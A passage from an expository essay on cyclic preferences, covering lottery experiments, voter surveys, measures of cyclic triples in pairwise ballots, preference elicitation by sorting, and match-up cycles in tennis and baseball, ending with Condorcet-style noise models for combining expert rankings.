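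May's experiment shows how much information is lost when we look only at proportions. The three links in his cycle received 39, 57 and 33 votes, which add up to 129. If all 62 students had submitted rankings, the total could have been at most 124, or two per student. From the totals alone, we can infer only that at least five ballots were cyclic, but the actual number was 17.

Pooling people's choices can also make preferences look cyclic when no individual's are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which each participant compared all 136 pairs of 17 snacks once. The pooled choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, and the paper tests whether this is simply because people like different snacks.

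A better approach is to keep each person's three answers together as a ballot, and then ask all three questions again. Butler and Pogrebna did this with 100 students and 11 sets of three lotteries, and paid each student according to one randomly selected choice. In their fourth set, each lottery had three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
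| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

The most common answer was to prefer Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y. Of the 100 students, 59 gave this cycle in the first round, 42 gave it in the second, and 26 gave it both times. About 26 per cent of ballots were cyclic across the ten sets designed to produce cycles, compared with 6 per cent for a control set.

Cycles were more common among answers that students repeated, whereas they should have been rarer there if they came from slips. Students gave the same three answers in both rounds on 366 occasions, and 117 of these repeated ballots (32 per cent) were cyclic. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles than the less consistent half.

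Changes in students' rankings can't explain the fourth set either. If a student drew a new ranking for each question, the probability of a particular cycle would be at most 8/27 (about 30 per cent), as in Rubinstein and Segal's sampling model. The students' rates of 59 and 42 per cent are well above that.

Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries at once. If a student's rankings come from the same mixture in both tasks, she can't put Y first more often than she chooses it over Z. But the students put Y first 48.5 per cent of the time and chose it over Z only 35.5 per cent. They may have judged the lotteries differently when they saw all three together, so this result is stronger evidence against a fixed mixture of rankings than for cyclic preferences.

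Butler and Pogrebna based their lotteries on the rule of choosing whichever option will probably do better, but most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction this rule predicts. Birnbaum points out that regret theory, which gives extra weight to large differences between outcomes, predicts the direction they found.

Birnbaum also reanalysed the answers with a model that separates preferences from errors. In the model, each person has one settled pattern of preferences, which may be cyclic, and each question has its own error rate, estimated from disagreements between the two rounds. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51, 34 and 38 per cent of students had the same cycle. The average over all sets was 18 per cent. However, the 51 per cent estimate comes from the fourth set, which the model fits badly.

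The same lotteries later produced fewer cycles with new participants. When 22 people answered the questions from four of the most cyclic sets 60 times each, seven showed some sign of cyclic preferences. Among 220 undergraduates who answered those questions reasonably consistently, the estimated share of cyclic preferences was only about 3 per cent. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) observed only a few cycles, even though they measured each participant's preferences and designed choices to suit that person. Some sets of lotteries can evidently produce repeatable cycles in some groups of people, but nobody can yet predict reliably when they will.

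### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) try to settle the dispute by looking at how long people take to choose. People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. If someone prefers x to y but sometimes chooses y by mistake, those mistakes should tend to be slow, because they are most likely when the person is close to indifferent.

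Let $F_{xy}(t)$ be the proportion of her choices of x over y that took no longer than time $t$. The method concludes that she prefers x to y only if, for every $t$,

$$P_{xy}F_{xy}(t) \ge P_{yx}F_{yx}(t)$$

In other words, whatever time limit we set, she must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. Suppose her speed depends only on how strongly she leans towards one option at that moment, and that she chooses faster when she leans more strongly. The condition then implies that, above any given strength, she leans towards x at least as often as towards y, so her average leaning can't be towards y.

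If a person's preferences come from utilities, the person's average leanings between pairs of options can't form a cycle, even if the utilities fluctuate. The average leaning between two options is the difference between their average utilities, and the options can be ranked by average utility.

The first adviser's choices show how the method handles changing rankings. She chooses a over b on Mondays and Fridays, when she ranks a just above b, but b over a on Wednesdays, when she ranks b first and a last. Her Wednesday choice should be the fastest, so her quickest choices favor b, and the method gives no grounds for concluding that she prefers a to b.

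Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier lottery experiments, one with 60 participants and one with 30. They listed the sequences of lotteries that could form a cycle and kept those for which the method could determine every preference. This left 21 per cent of the sequences for the average participant in the larger experiment and 54 per cent in the smaller one. Of the remaining sequences, 19 per cent were cycles in the larger experiment and 14 per cent in the smaller one. In a typical cycle, a person repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, but then preferred the first lottery to the last. This is the opposite of the cycle Tversky expected.

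The paper calls this conclusive evidence of cyclic preferences. It is the strongest evidence so far, because errors and changing utilities can't explain it if the assumption about speed is right. But the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If the first adviser took equally long to choose on all three days, the method would find a cyclic preference that she doesn't have.

### When the options on offer carry information

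A person can also choose in a cycle because she learns something different about the options from each pair she is offered. *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (Kirchsteiger and Puppe, 1996) describes a woman who eats at three unfamiliar restaurants. The first offers salmon or steak. She doubts that the kitchen is any good, so she has the salmon. The second offers frog legs or salmon, and she has the frog legs. The third offers frog legs or steak. She takes frog legs as the sign of a good restaurant, so she has the steak.

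Her choices form a cycle, but her ranking is transitive: well-cooked steak, frog legs, salmon, badly cooked steak. An observer who writes down "steak" on both occasions treats her first preference and her last as the same option. Inspecting the steaks wouldn't help, because she chose according to her beliefs about them, which may have been wrong.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that a person's choices can be cyclic even if she learns very little from which pair of options she is offered. In their model, she doesn't know the quality of three options x, y and z, so she assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings. These probabilities may depend on which pair she is offered. The theorem covers any rule that turns her beliefs into a definite choice, as long as she chooses the better option whenever she is certain which one is better. For every such rule, some beliefs lead to a cycle,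 and her beliefs for the three pairs can be as close together as we like without being identical.

The proof uses the fact that her choice between x and y must switch somewhere as she goes from being certain that x is better to being certain that y is. The same is true of y and z. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some belief both choices are about to switch. If she would choose z over x at that belief, a tiny change in her beliefs when she sees x and y can make her choose x, and another when she sees y and z can make her choose y, which completes the cycle. If she would choose x over z, similar changes produce the opposite cycle.

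The theorem doesn't show how often people have such beliefs. The explanation seems most plausible for voters who face a series of two-candidate contests, since a politician's decision to enter a race may be evidence about her opponent. It is less plausible for a single ballot, because a voter who has seen the whole list has the same information whichever pair she compares.

### Voters comparing politicians

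Most of the laboratory evidence comes from lotteries that researchers designed to produce cycles, and ordinary choices may be different. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) examines how often inconsistent choices among many goods involve a failure of transitivity. Some inconsistencies involve only two baskets of goods, as when a household chooses A when it could have had B, and later chooses B when it could have had A. On average, only 7.7 per cent of the inconsistencies depended on a longer chain.

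There is little direct evidence from voters. *Rationality and Rationalistic Choice in the California Recall* (Alvarez and Kiewiet, 2009) reports the most direct test, a telephone survey of 1,500 registered voters in the ten days before California's 2003 recall election. The survey paired the four main candidates in all six possible ways and asked respondents to choose one from each pair, varying the order of the questions. Only 3.3 per cent of respondents violated transitivity, some of them through a tie rather than a full cycle. If respondents had chosen by tossing a coin, 62.5 per cent of them would have given cyclic answers.

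Slips alone could explain a figure as low as 3.3 per cent. If a voter ranks four candidates, a slip on any of the three pairs that aren't neighbours in her ranking produces a cyclic ballot, so a slip rate of just over 1 per cent per question would be enough. The survey asked each question only once, so it can't show whether any of the cycles would have recurred.

Alvarez and Kiewiet knew of only two earlier studies of the question, both of which found somewhat more violations. *The Nature of Utility Functions in Mass Publics* (Brady and Ansolabehere, 1989) used a survey about the 1976 presidential primaries. About 7 per cent of respondents violated transitivity over five Democrats, and more than 20 per cent did so when the list also included Gerald Ford, a Republican. The political scientist Benjamin Radcliff used American election surveys from 1972 to 1984 and found almost no violations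 with three candidates, about 8 per cent with four and over 15 per cent with five. Longer lists also give respondents more chances to create a cycle by mistake, so the increase doesn't show that voters have cyclic preferences.

All three studies were American, and none of them picked options likely to produce a cycle and then repeated the questions, as Butler and Pogrebna did with lotteries. They therefore show that cyclic ballots are uncommon with a handful of well-known politicians, but not how voters would respond to candidates who each excelled on a different criterion.

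Missing preferences were much more common than cyclic ones. Only about half of the respondents in California ranked all four candidates without a tie or a gap, and a similar proportion did so for Brady and Ansolabehere's five Democrats. Brady and Ansolabehere conclude that voters are indifferent between two candidates when the perceived difference falls below some threshold.

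## Pairwise questions when there are many candidates

Choosing between two candidates is much easier than ranking 20. A voter may not even know her own ranking until someone asks the right questions. Conitzer (2009) argues in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that a series of comparisons gives her a systematic way to work it out. Elkind and Shah note in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that most systems with a great many options therefore collect votes piece by piece, for instance as pairwise comparisons, and that the resulting ballots may be cyclic.

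Pairwise questions also allow cyclic answers, which a ranking rules out. The statistician Kendall points out in *Further contributions to the theory of paired comparisons* (1954) that such answers may arise because people weigh several factors at once. One of Kendall's reasons for using pairs was to give these effects "a chance to show themselves". But ordinary mistakes can also produce cyclic answers, and people make many mistakes when the list is long.

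### How slips add up

Suppose a voter has a firm ranking of 20 candidates and compares all 190 pairs, and each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Any three candidates then form a cyclic triple with probability $e(1-e)$, just as on a ballot with only three. But there are 1,140 triples among 20 candidates, so if $e$ is 10 per cent, her ballot will have about 103 cyclic triples on average.

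| Chance of a slip | Average wrong answers | Average cyclic triples | Ballots with no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.9 | 11 | 18 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 9.5 | 54 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 10 per cent | 19 | 103 | about 1 in 53 million |

A few slips can cause so many cycles because a single reversed pair forms a cyclic triple with every candidate ranked between the two, as with the 102 options earlier. Two randomly chosen candidates out of 20 have six others between them on average. Reversing two neighbours creates no cycle, so the ballot is still a consistent ranking, but it has those two candidates in the wrong order.

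The last column shows that we can learn almost nothing about a voter from a cycle somewhere on a long ballot, and that it would be odd to throw such ballots away. Mallows' model, a standard noise model for choosing a winner, assumes independent slips but discards any vote that contains a cycle and starts again. With 20 candidates and a slip rate of 10 per cent, it would discard about 53 million votes for each one it kept. Elkind and Shah propose a version that keeps every vote.

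### Counting the cycles

Since nearly every long ballot contains some cycles, it makes more sense to ask how many. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced the usual measure. We can calculate it without inspecting all 1,140 triples, because a triple that isn't cyclic always has exactly one candidate who beats the other two. A candidate with a Copeland score of $s$ beats $s$ rivals and is therefore the top candidate in $s(s-1)/2$ triples. With $n$ candidates, the number of cyclic triples is

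$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

This number is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. With 20 candidates, that means ten candidates with 10 wins and ten with 9, which gives 1,140 − 810 = 330 cyclic triples. In general, the maximum is $(n^3-n)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ if $n$ is even. The coefficient of consistence compares the actual count with this maximum:

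$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

The coefficient of consistence is 1 for a ranking and 0 for a ballot with as many cyclic triples as possible. For the voter who makes a mistake on 10 per cent of the questions, it is about 1 − 103/330 = 0.69 on average.

Someone who tosses a coin for every pair gets a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, or 285 cycles, for a coefficient of 0.14. The standard deviation of the count is about 15 for this person and about 26 for the voter who slips, so the two are easy to tell apart. With only three candidates, though, a coin-tosser's average coefficient is 0.75. Comparing coefficients from lists of different lengths is therefore misleading, since 0.7 is respectable for a list of 20 but poor for a list of three.

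Johanson and Gips (1993), in *Paired Comparison Intransitivity*, recommend counting cyclic triples to identify people who misunderstood the task or answered without thinking. They asked high school principals to compare nine traits of applicants for teaching jobs, two at a time. The 203 principals who answered all 36 questions averaged 3.85 cyclic triples out of a possible 30, and 39 of them had none. If every principal had a ranking and mistakenly answered just under 5 per cent of the questions against it, the average would be the same and the standard deviation would be 3.6, close to the observed 3.8.

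Principals who had named a cognitive trait as the single most desirable in an earlier question averaged 5.67 cyclic triples, while those who had named an affective trait averaged 3.64. Principals mostly chose affective traits in the pairwise questions, and Johanson and Gips infer that this choice was harder for those who also valued cognitive ones, a difficulty that a ranking would not have shown.

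Some people also produce more cycles than others, whatever the topic. In *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, Hendel (1977) gave 634 students questionnaires of 190 pairs about jobs, partners or food. The number of cycles varied with both the topic and the student. In another study, *Paired comparisons intransitivity*, Hendel tested two groups of school students twice, two years apart, and found correlations of 0.34 and 0.44 between their first and second scores. Carelessness may also be a lasting trait, so these correlations don't show that the students had cyclic preferences.

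### Slips, near-ties and systematic cycles

The formula for $d$ uses only the candidates' win totals, so two ballots with the same totals have the same coefficient, whatever caused the cycles. The next two voters get nearly the same coefficient as the voter who slips.

The first voter chooses like Tversky's employer. Twenty applicants are listed from most to least experienced, and each has a slightly higher IQ score than the one before. The voter prefers the more experienced of two applicants if they are at most three places apart, and otherwise the one with the higher score. Her ballot has 92 cyclic triples and a coefficient of 0.72, although she made no mistakes. The second voter firmly ranks her top six candidates above all the others but can't tell the remaining 14 apart, so she guesses between them. Her ballot has 91 cyclic triples on average, which also gives a coefficient of 0.72,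 and none of them includes any of her top six.

We can distinguish these voters by asking them every question again. If the voter who slips has a cyclic triple on her first ballot, the chance that she repeats it on her second is about 7 per cent. For the voter who guesses, the chance is 12.5 per cent. The voter who follows the employer's rule will repeat all 92 of her cycles.

Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, limited the number of repeated questions by repeating mainly those with suspicious answers. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, reanalysed their data on 327 students, who each answered 155 questions about ten goods and 11 sums of money. Peterson and Brown ordered each student's options by their number of wins and flagged the 3,688 choices (7 per cent of the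 total) that went against this order. At the end of the session, they repeated those questions unannounced, along with ten others per student. The students reversed 61 per cent of the flagged choices but only 9 per cent of the other repeated choices.

Most of the flagged choices were therefore not settled preferences. Flagged choices were also more common between options with similar win totals and became rarer as the session went on, which fits a mixture of near-ties and slips. Peterson and Brown conclude that the data support transitivity.

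Students were less likely to reverse a flagged choice when the two options' win totals were further apart, which is the opposite of what Kingsley had expected. If a flagged choice between two very unequal options was a slip, it should have been easy to correct. Some of these students may have meant their first answer, but Kingsley's model can't test this because it assumes that everyone's true preferences are transitive.

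The explanation for cyclic choices may also vary with the topic. *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior* (1972) used five questionnaires, including one with 105 pairs of statements about Vietnam, to examine whether cyclic choices are merely inconsistency. The results supported that view for three of them.

### More cycles than chance

A statistical test for cyclic preferences needs a definition of chance. Kendall and Babington Smith worked out how the number of cyclic triples varies when every answer is a coin toss. That baseline works well for detecting people who answer at random, but poorly for detecting people with cyclic preferences, because a ballot can't contain many more cyclic triples than coin tosses produce. With 20 candidates, coin tosses produce 285 cyclic triples on average, and the maximum is 330.

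*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* gives an extreme example in which candidates belong to three groups, rock, paper and scissors. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper and paper always beats rock, while two candidates from the same group are evenly matched. If candidates join the groups at random, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average, the same as if a coin toss decided every pair. The average coefficient is therefore the same for a voter with this systematic cycle as for one who has no preferences.

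A more useful baseline is a voter who has a ranking but sometimes slips. The paper covers this case as part of a much larger family of models, in which each candidate has a hidden position drawn at random, and the chance that one candidate beats another depends on their two positions. It shows that as the number of candidates $n$ grows, the count's typical deviation from its average grows like $n^{3/2}$ for coin tosses, $n^2$ for a constant slip rate and $n^{5/2}$ for many other models. The coin-toss formula therefore underestimates how much the count can vary by chance for a voter who slips.

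The paper's solution is to test which of these cases the data resemble, then calculate a confidence interval for the coefficient accordingly. With enough candidates, the interval is valid for every model in the family.

To use the coefficient as a test for cyclic preferences, we also need to know the voter's slip rate, which we can estimate by repeating some questions. A voter with a constant slip rate $e$ changes her answer to a repeated question with probability $2e(1-e)$, and on a long list her coefficient should be about $1-4e(1-e)$. If she changes 18 per cent of her answers, her slip rate is 10 per cent and her coefficient should be about 0.64. An interval for her coefficient entirely below 0.64 would mean that she has more cycles than these slips explain. Near-ties could still cause the extra cycles if she can tell only the most different candidates apart. The method also relies on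 long lists, and 20 candidates may be too few.

Even a good test of this kind detects cycles without showing which candidates are involved. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) make this criticism of the whole line of work since 1940. Their method splits the strength of each preference into a part that comes from giving each candidate a score and a part that comes from cycles. They then look for the smallest set of cyclic triples that accounts for the cyclic part.

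Splitting a voter's preferences into scores and a cycle can reveal a cyclic tendency even when her preferences are transitive. Suppose she prefers a to b by 2 points, b to c by 2 points, and a to c by 1 point. She ranks them abc, so a count of cyclic triples finds none. But if her preferences came from scores alone, she would prefer a to c by 4 points. Singh and Davidov would split her preferences into scores that put each candidate 1 point above the next, plus a cycle with a strength of 1 point on each pair.

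### Sorting instead of asking everything

Few voters would answer 190 questions once, let alone twice. If we assume the voter has a ranking, we can ask far fewer, because once she has chosen a over b and b over c, we can infer that she prefers a to c. Finding her ranking is then the same problem as sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Sixty-one answers can distinguish at most $2^{61}$ rankings, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> rankings of 20 candidates. So 61 questions are not always enough, but 62 are if we use a method called merge insertion.

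An efficient sorting method never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so it can never find a cycle. Consider voter 5 from the first example, who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Whichever two questions she answers first, her answers fit together into a ranking, and the questioning stops:

| Pairs asked | Pair inferred | Recorded ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, b or c | a over c | abc |
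| b or c, a or c | b over a | bca |
| a or c, a or b | c over b | cab |

Each time, the inferred preference is the opposite of her real one. The choice of questions determines which candidate comes first on her ballot, and it can also determine who wins the election. The other four voters in that example are tied 2–2 between a and b, and all of them prefer b to c. The Condorcet winner is a if her recorded ballot is abc or cab, and b if it is bca. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore choose between a and b without breaking any rule, and no one could tell from the ballots.

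Sorting also increases the effect of a slip. Suppose a voter has correctly sorted 15 candidates and now has to place a sixteenth, who is really her favourite. The quickest way is to compare the new candidate with the middle one, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. If she slips on the first question and answers the other three correctly, her favourite ends up ninth. If she had compared every pair and made the same single slip, her favourite would have won 14 of 15 comparisons and tied for first.

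### When the candidates have a known order

We can ask even fewer questions if we know more about the voter. Conitzer studies the case where the candidates stand in a known order from left to right and the voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that of any two candidates on the same side of her favourite, she prefers the one closer to her favourite.

The questioner starts by finding the voter's favourite. If the voter prefers the right-hand of two neighbouring candidates in the middle, her favourite must be that candidate or someone further right, so one answer eliminates half the field. With 20 candidates, this takes at most five questions. Her second choice must be one of her favourite's two neighbours, and one more question settles which. Each later place goes to the nearest remaining candidate on the left or right, which again takes one question, and the last place needs none.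 The total is at most $m - 2 + \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ questions for $m$ candidates, or 23 for 20.

If the candidates also have exact positions, such as proposed budgets, and the voter prefers whichever is closer to her own ideal, eight questions are enough. Each answer shows which side of the midpoint between two candidates her ideal lies on, and the 190 midpoints divide the line into at most 191 segments.

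| Assumption about the voter | Possible ballots | Questions that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2<sup>190</sup> | 190 |
| She has a ranking | about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 62 |
| It is single-peaked in a known order | 524,288 | 23 |
| She ranks by distance, with known positions | at most 191 | 8 |

Conitzer shows that if voters' preferences are single-peaked but the order of the candidates is unknown, one other voter's complete ranking can take the place of the order, and at most $4m-6$ questions are needed for $m$ candidates. For 20 candidates the maximum is 74, which is more than ordinary sorting needs. In the worst case, the method needs fewer questions than merge insertion only when there are 34 or more candidates.

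All these savings depend on voters' preferences actually being single-peaked. Suppose the candidates are left, centre and right, and a voter likes left best, right second and centre least. Conitzer's method first asks her to choose between centre and right. She truthfully chooses right, and from that one answer the questioner concludes that her ranking is right, centre, left, which puts her real favourite last. Conitzer considers requiring everyone to report single-peaked preferences, which would prevent cycles in the pooled comparison, but calls the merits of this debatable because it forces some voters to misreport.

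An election designer therefore has to choose between asking redundant questions, which can expose cycles and mistakes, and asking fewer questions by assuming that there are none. A designer who wants to find out about cyclic preferences needs the redundant questions, but comparing every pair mostly wastes voters' time when the list is long and they almost certainly have rankings.

### Ballots left incomplete

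In practice, many pairwise ballots fall between these extremes, because voters give up or the organisers lack the resources to ask about every pair. Hazon, Aumann and colleagues (2012) add in *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* that votes can get lost on an unreliable network.

Missing answers quickly hide cycles, because a triple can be checked only if the voter has compared all three of its pairs. If she answers a random half of the 190 questions, only about 140 of the 1,140 triples are complete. The voter who slips 10 per cent of the time would then show about 13 cyclic triples instead of 103. An incomplete ballot can also contain a longer cycle without any cyclic triple. Suppose she prefers w to x, x to y, y to z and z to w, but has not compared w with y or x with z. No triple is complete, but completing the ballot would always produce a cyclic one.

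Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, give a least-squares method for scoring the candidates that works even when much of the data is missing, together with a measure of how well the scores fit. But the measure is informative only if some answers are redundant. Nineteen comparisons are enough to link 20 candidates in a chain, and since they can't contradict each other, some set of scores will fit them perfectly even if the voter's preferences are cyclic.

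Researchers can also fill the gaps by assumption. Peterson and Brown's 21 options form 210 pairs, but they asked about only 155. The other 55 were pairs of sums of money, and according to the U.S. Forest Service files on the experiment, the researchers entered the larger sum as the winner each time. Even with this seemingly safe assumption, a smaller sum occasionally had more wins than a larger one, because a student had chosen it over more of the goods.

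Hazon and colleagues describe two ways to represent the missing part of a voter's preferences. One is to record the known part of her ranking and consider every way of completing it. The other, which they use, is to assign a probability to each ranking she might have. Both assume that her complete ballot would be a ranking, so neither allows for a cyclic preference among the pairs she wasn't asked about.

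A designer who suspects intransitive preferences can instead sort first and then ask about some of the pairs that sorting skipped. With 20 candidates, sorting skips at least 128 pairs, and asking about even a small random sample of them provides a check. For voter 5, one extra question would be enough, because sorting always infers the wrong preference for the pair it skips.

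## Expert predictions, and facts that may themselves be cyclic

In Yang's betting example, a company asks several experts to name the winner of every pending match and then combines their lists by a vote. If the company only needs a forecast for each match, it can bet with the majority of experts on that match, even if the combined forecasts form a cycle. The cycle matters when the company also wants to know who the best player is.

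An expert who wants to get as many matches right as possible should name the favourite in each one, so a cyclic list is the best forecast only if the favourites themselves form a cycle. Suppose that a is stronger than b, b is stronger than c, and the stronger player wins each match with a probability of 60 per cent. The results then form a cycle 24 per cent of the time, but nobody can foresee which upsets will cause it, so the best forecast is still the ranking abc.

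### Cycles in tennis and fencing

Playing styles can create a cycle of favourites among players. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2025) gives the example of three leading players of the 2000s. Rafael Nadal won 24 of his 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. Nadal's high-bouncing forehands troubled Federer's one-handed backhand, Federer's slices disrupted Davydenko's rhythm, and Davydenko hit the ball early and flat enough to neutralise Nadal's spin.

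The weakest result in this cycle, Davydenko's lead over Nadal, could easily be luck. If the two were evenly matched, Davydenko would have led after 11 matches half the time. The records also mix different surfaces, and Davydenko's success against Nadal came on hard courts rather than clay, so the cycle may not exist on any single surface.

Clegg and Cartlidge also counted cycles among triples of professional players who had all faced each other. In matches from 2022 to 2025, 12.4 per cent of these triples were cyclic for men and 13.9 per cent for women, compared with the 25 per cent expected if coin tosses decided every match. But about two thirds of the pairs who had met had played only once, so a single upset could decide which player counted as better. The bookmaker's favourites lost 31 per cent of the matches. If players had a fixed ranking and favourites lost that often, roughly a fifth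 of triples would be cyclic, so upsets alone could explain the cycles.

A more careful comparison also found no sign that cyclic match-ups are common. Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*, rated the players in tennis and fencing, then simulated every match again using only the difference in ratings. The real results in men's tennis and men's sabre contained fewer cyclic triples than the simulated ones. Some players may still have genuinely cyclic match-ups, since a few could go unnoticed in the total.

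Better forecasts from a model that can represent cycles would be another kind of evidence for them. Clegg and Cartlidge built such a model, and it picked the winner in 65.7 per cent of matches, against 65.8 per cent for a standard rating system. Combining the two improved the forecasts slightly. But the improvement can't be credited to cycles, because the combination also helped when the players had no opponents in common, and the extra benefit on cyclic match-ups, compared with transitive ones, was not statistically significant.

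### Separating skill from match-ups

The usual statistical model of paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each player $i$ a single skill $r_i$. The odds of winning depend only on the difference in skill:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = r_i - r_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. This model can't produce cyclic favourites, because the favourite is always the player with more skill. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, and each pair met equally often, the model would give every player an even chance in every match, although each result is certain.

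Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, add a term $\theta_{ij}$ for each pair:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = r_i - r_j + \theta_{ij}, \qquad \theta_{ji} = -\theta_{ij}$$

The skills form the ranking part. The extra term measures how much better $i$ does against $j$ than their skills suggest.

For three players, we can calculate both parts by hand, using the split by Singh and Davidov that an earlier section applied to strengths of preference. We add the log-odds around the cycle and divide by three to get the cyclic part of each link. The remainder fits a set of skill ratings, one for each player. For the tennis players, the log-odds are 0.41 for Nadal over Federer, 2.25 for Federer over Davydenko and 0.18 for Davydenko over Nadal. They add up to 2.84, so the cyclic part of each link is 0.95.

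| Match | Actual share of wins | Share predicted by skill alone |
|---|---|---|
| Federer against Nadal | 40 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Nadal against Davydenko | 45 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Federer against Davydenko | 90 per cent | 79 per cent |

The ranking part puts Federer first, Nadal second and Davydenko third, and the cyclic part is strong enough to reverse two of the three results. But if each player is one step more skilled than the next, the favourites form a cycle only when the cyclic part is more than twice the size of a step. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) compares the two parts for a whole set of players, using a measure that exceeds 1 when the cyclic part is larger.

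With more players, it is easy to mistake luck for a match-up effect. A league of 15 teams has 105 pairs, so a model with a separate term for each pair would fit the past results perfectly but predict badly. Spearing and colleagues therefore sort the pairs into a few groups, use the same term for every pair in a group, and estimate the number of groups from the data.

They fitted the model to American League baseball for each season from 2010 to 2018. For 2018, they started with a 14 per cent probability that no extra terms were needed, and after using the data they estimated it at zero. Baltimore had a much weaker team than Tampa Bay that season but won 11 of the 19 games between them. The model estimated Baltimore's odds of beating Tampa Bay at about 2.2 times the Bradley–Terry estimate.

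Spearing and colleagues tested the forecasts by fitting the models to 70 per cent of each season's games and predicting the rest. Over the nine seasons, their model improved on coin-tossing 2.8 times as much as the Bradley–Terry model did. The improvement is small in absolute terms, because baseball is hard to predict. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual winners works out at about 50.9 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model and 52.4 per cent for the new one, compared with 50 per cent for coin-tossing.

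These results are good evidence that skill alone doesn't determine who wins, but weaker evidence of cycles. A match-up term can change a favourite's chance of winning without changing which team is the favourite, and Spearing and colleagues don't count how many triples of teams had cyclic favourites. They also chose the test games at random. Baseball teams usually play each other several days in a row, so the model could be trained on one game of a series and tested on another. Some of the apparent match-up effects may therefore reflect who was injured or pitching that week.

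In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) suggest that match-up effects arise in much the same way as cycles in the comparison of universities on three criteria. In their model, each player has several skills, such as attack, defence and endurance, and whoever does better on most of them wins the match. A player's form on each skill also varies randomly from match to match. With three skills, the model can reproduce any set of win probabilities among three players.

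Makhijani and Ugander also prove that every model with cyclic favourites is harder to fit than the Bradley–Terry model, because its likelihood cannot be log-concave. A log-concave likelihood has, roughly, a single peak that a computer can find by always moving uphill. If the likelihood were log-concave, averaging several match-ups would give the first player a chance of winning at least as high as the geometric mean of the first players' chances in the original match-ups. Suppose that a is the favourite against b, b against c, and c against a. The first player in the averaged match-up would then have to win more than half the time. But both players in that match-up are the average of a, b and c, so each must win half the time.

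### Condorcet's noise model, with and without cycles

The company's experts report only winners, not probabilities, and they make mistakes. To combine their lists, we need a model of how those mistakes arise. Mallows' model, the modern form of Condorcet's approach, assumes that there is a true ranking and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability $p > 1/2$. It discards cyclic votes.

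The probability of a particular ranking then depends only on its distance from the true one. Each additional pair on which they disagree multiplies the probability by

$$\varphi = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

$\varphi$ measures the noise, and is close to 0 when voters are nearly always right and close to 1 when they are nearly guessing. If $p$ is 75 per cent, $\varphi$ is one third, so a ranking with two mistakes is a ninth as likely as the true one.

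Elkind and Shah change the model by letting voters keep their cyclic ballots and by allowing the truth to be any tournament, with all tournaments equally likely at the start. The true tournament may have no Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every other), so they look for the candidate most likely to be one.

Suppose $n_{ab}$ experts favour a over b and $n_{ba}$ favour b over a. If a truly beats b, the probability of these judgments is $p^{n_{ab}}(1-p)^{n_{ba}}$, and if b truly beats a, it is $p^{n_{ba}}(1-p)^{n_{ab}}$. Both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that a truly beats b is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

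$$\frac{p^{n_{ab}}(1-p)^{n_{ba}}}{p^{n_{ab}}(1-p)^{n_{ba}}+p^{n_{ba}}(1-p)^{n_{ab}}} = \frac{1}{1+\varphi^{\,n_{ab}-n_{ba}}}$$

Only the margin matters. Since the pairs are independent in this model, we can multiply these probabilities to find the chance that a beats everyone. The most likely Condorcet winner is therefore the candidate with the smallest score

$$S(a) = \prod_{b\neq a}\left(1+\varphi^{\,n_{ab}-n_{ba}}\right)$$

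and the probability that a is the true Condorcet winner is $1/S(a)$.

### Five experts

We can use the five ballots from the first section as experts' lists: abc, abc, bac, bca, and the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The experts favour a over b by 3 to 2, a over c by 3 to 2, and b over c by 5 to 0. The scores are

$$S(a) = (1+\varphi)^2, \qquad S(b) = (1+\varphi^{-1})(1+\varphi^5), \qquad S(c) = (1+\varphi^{-1})(1+\varphi^{-5})$$

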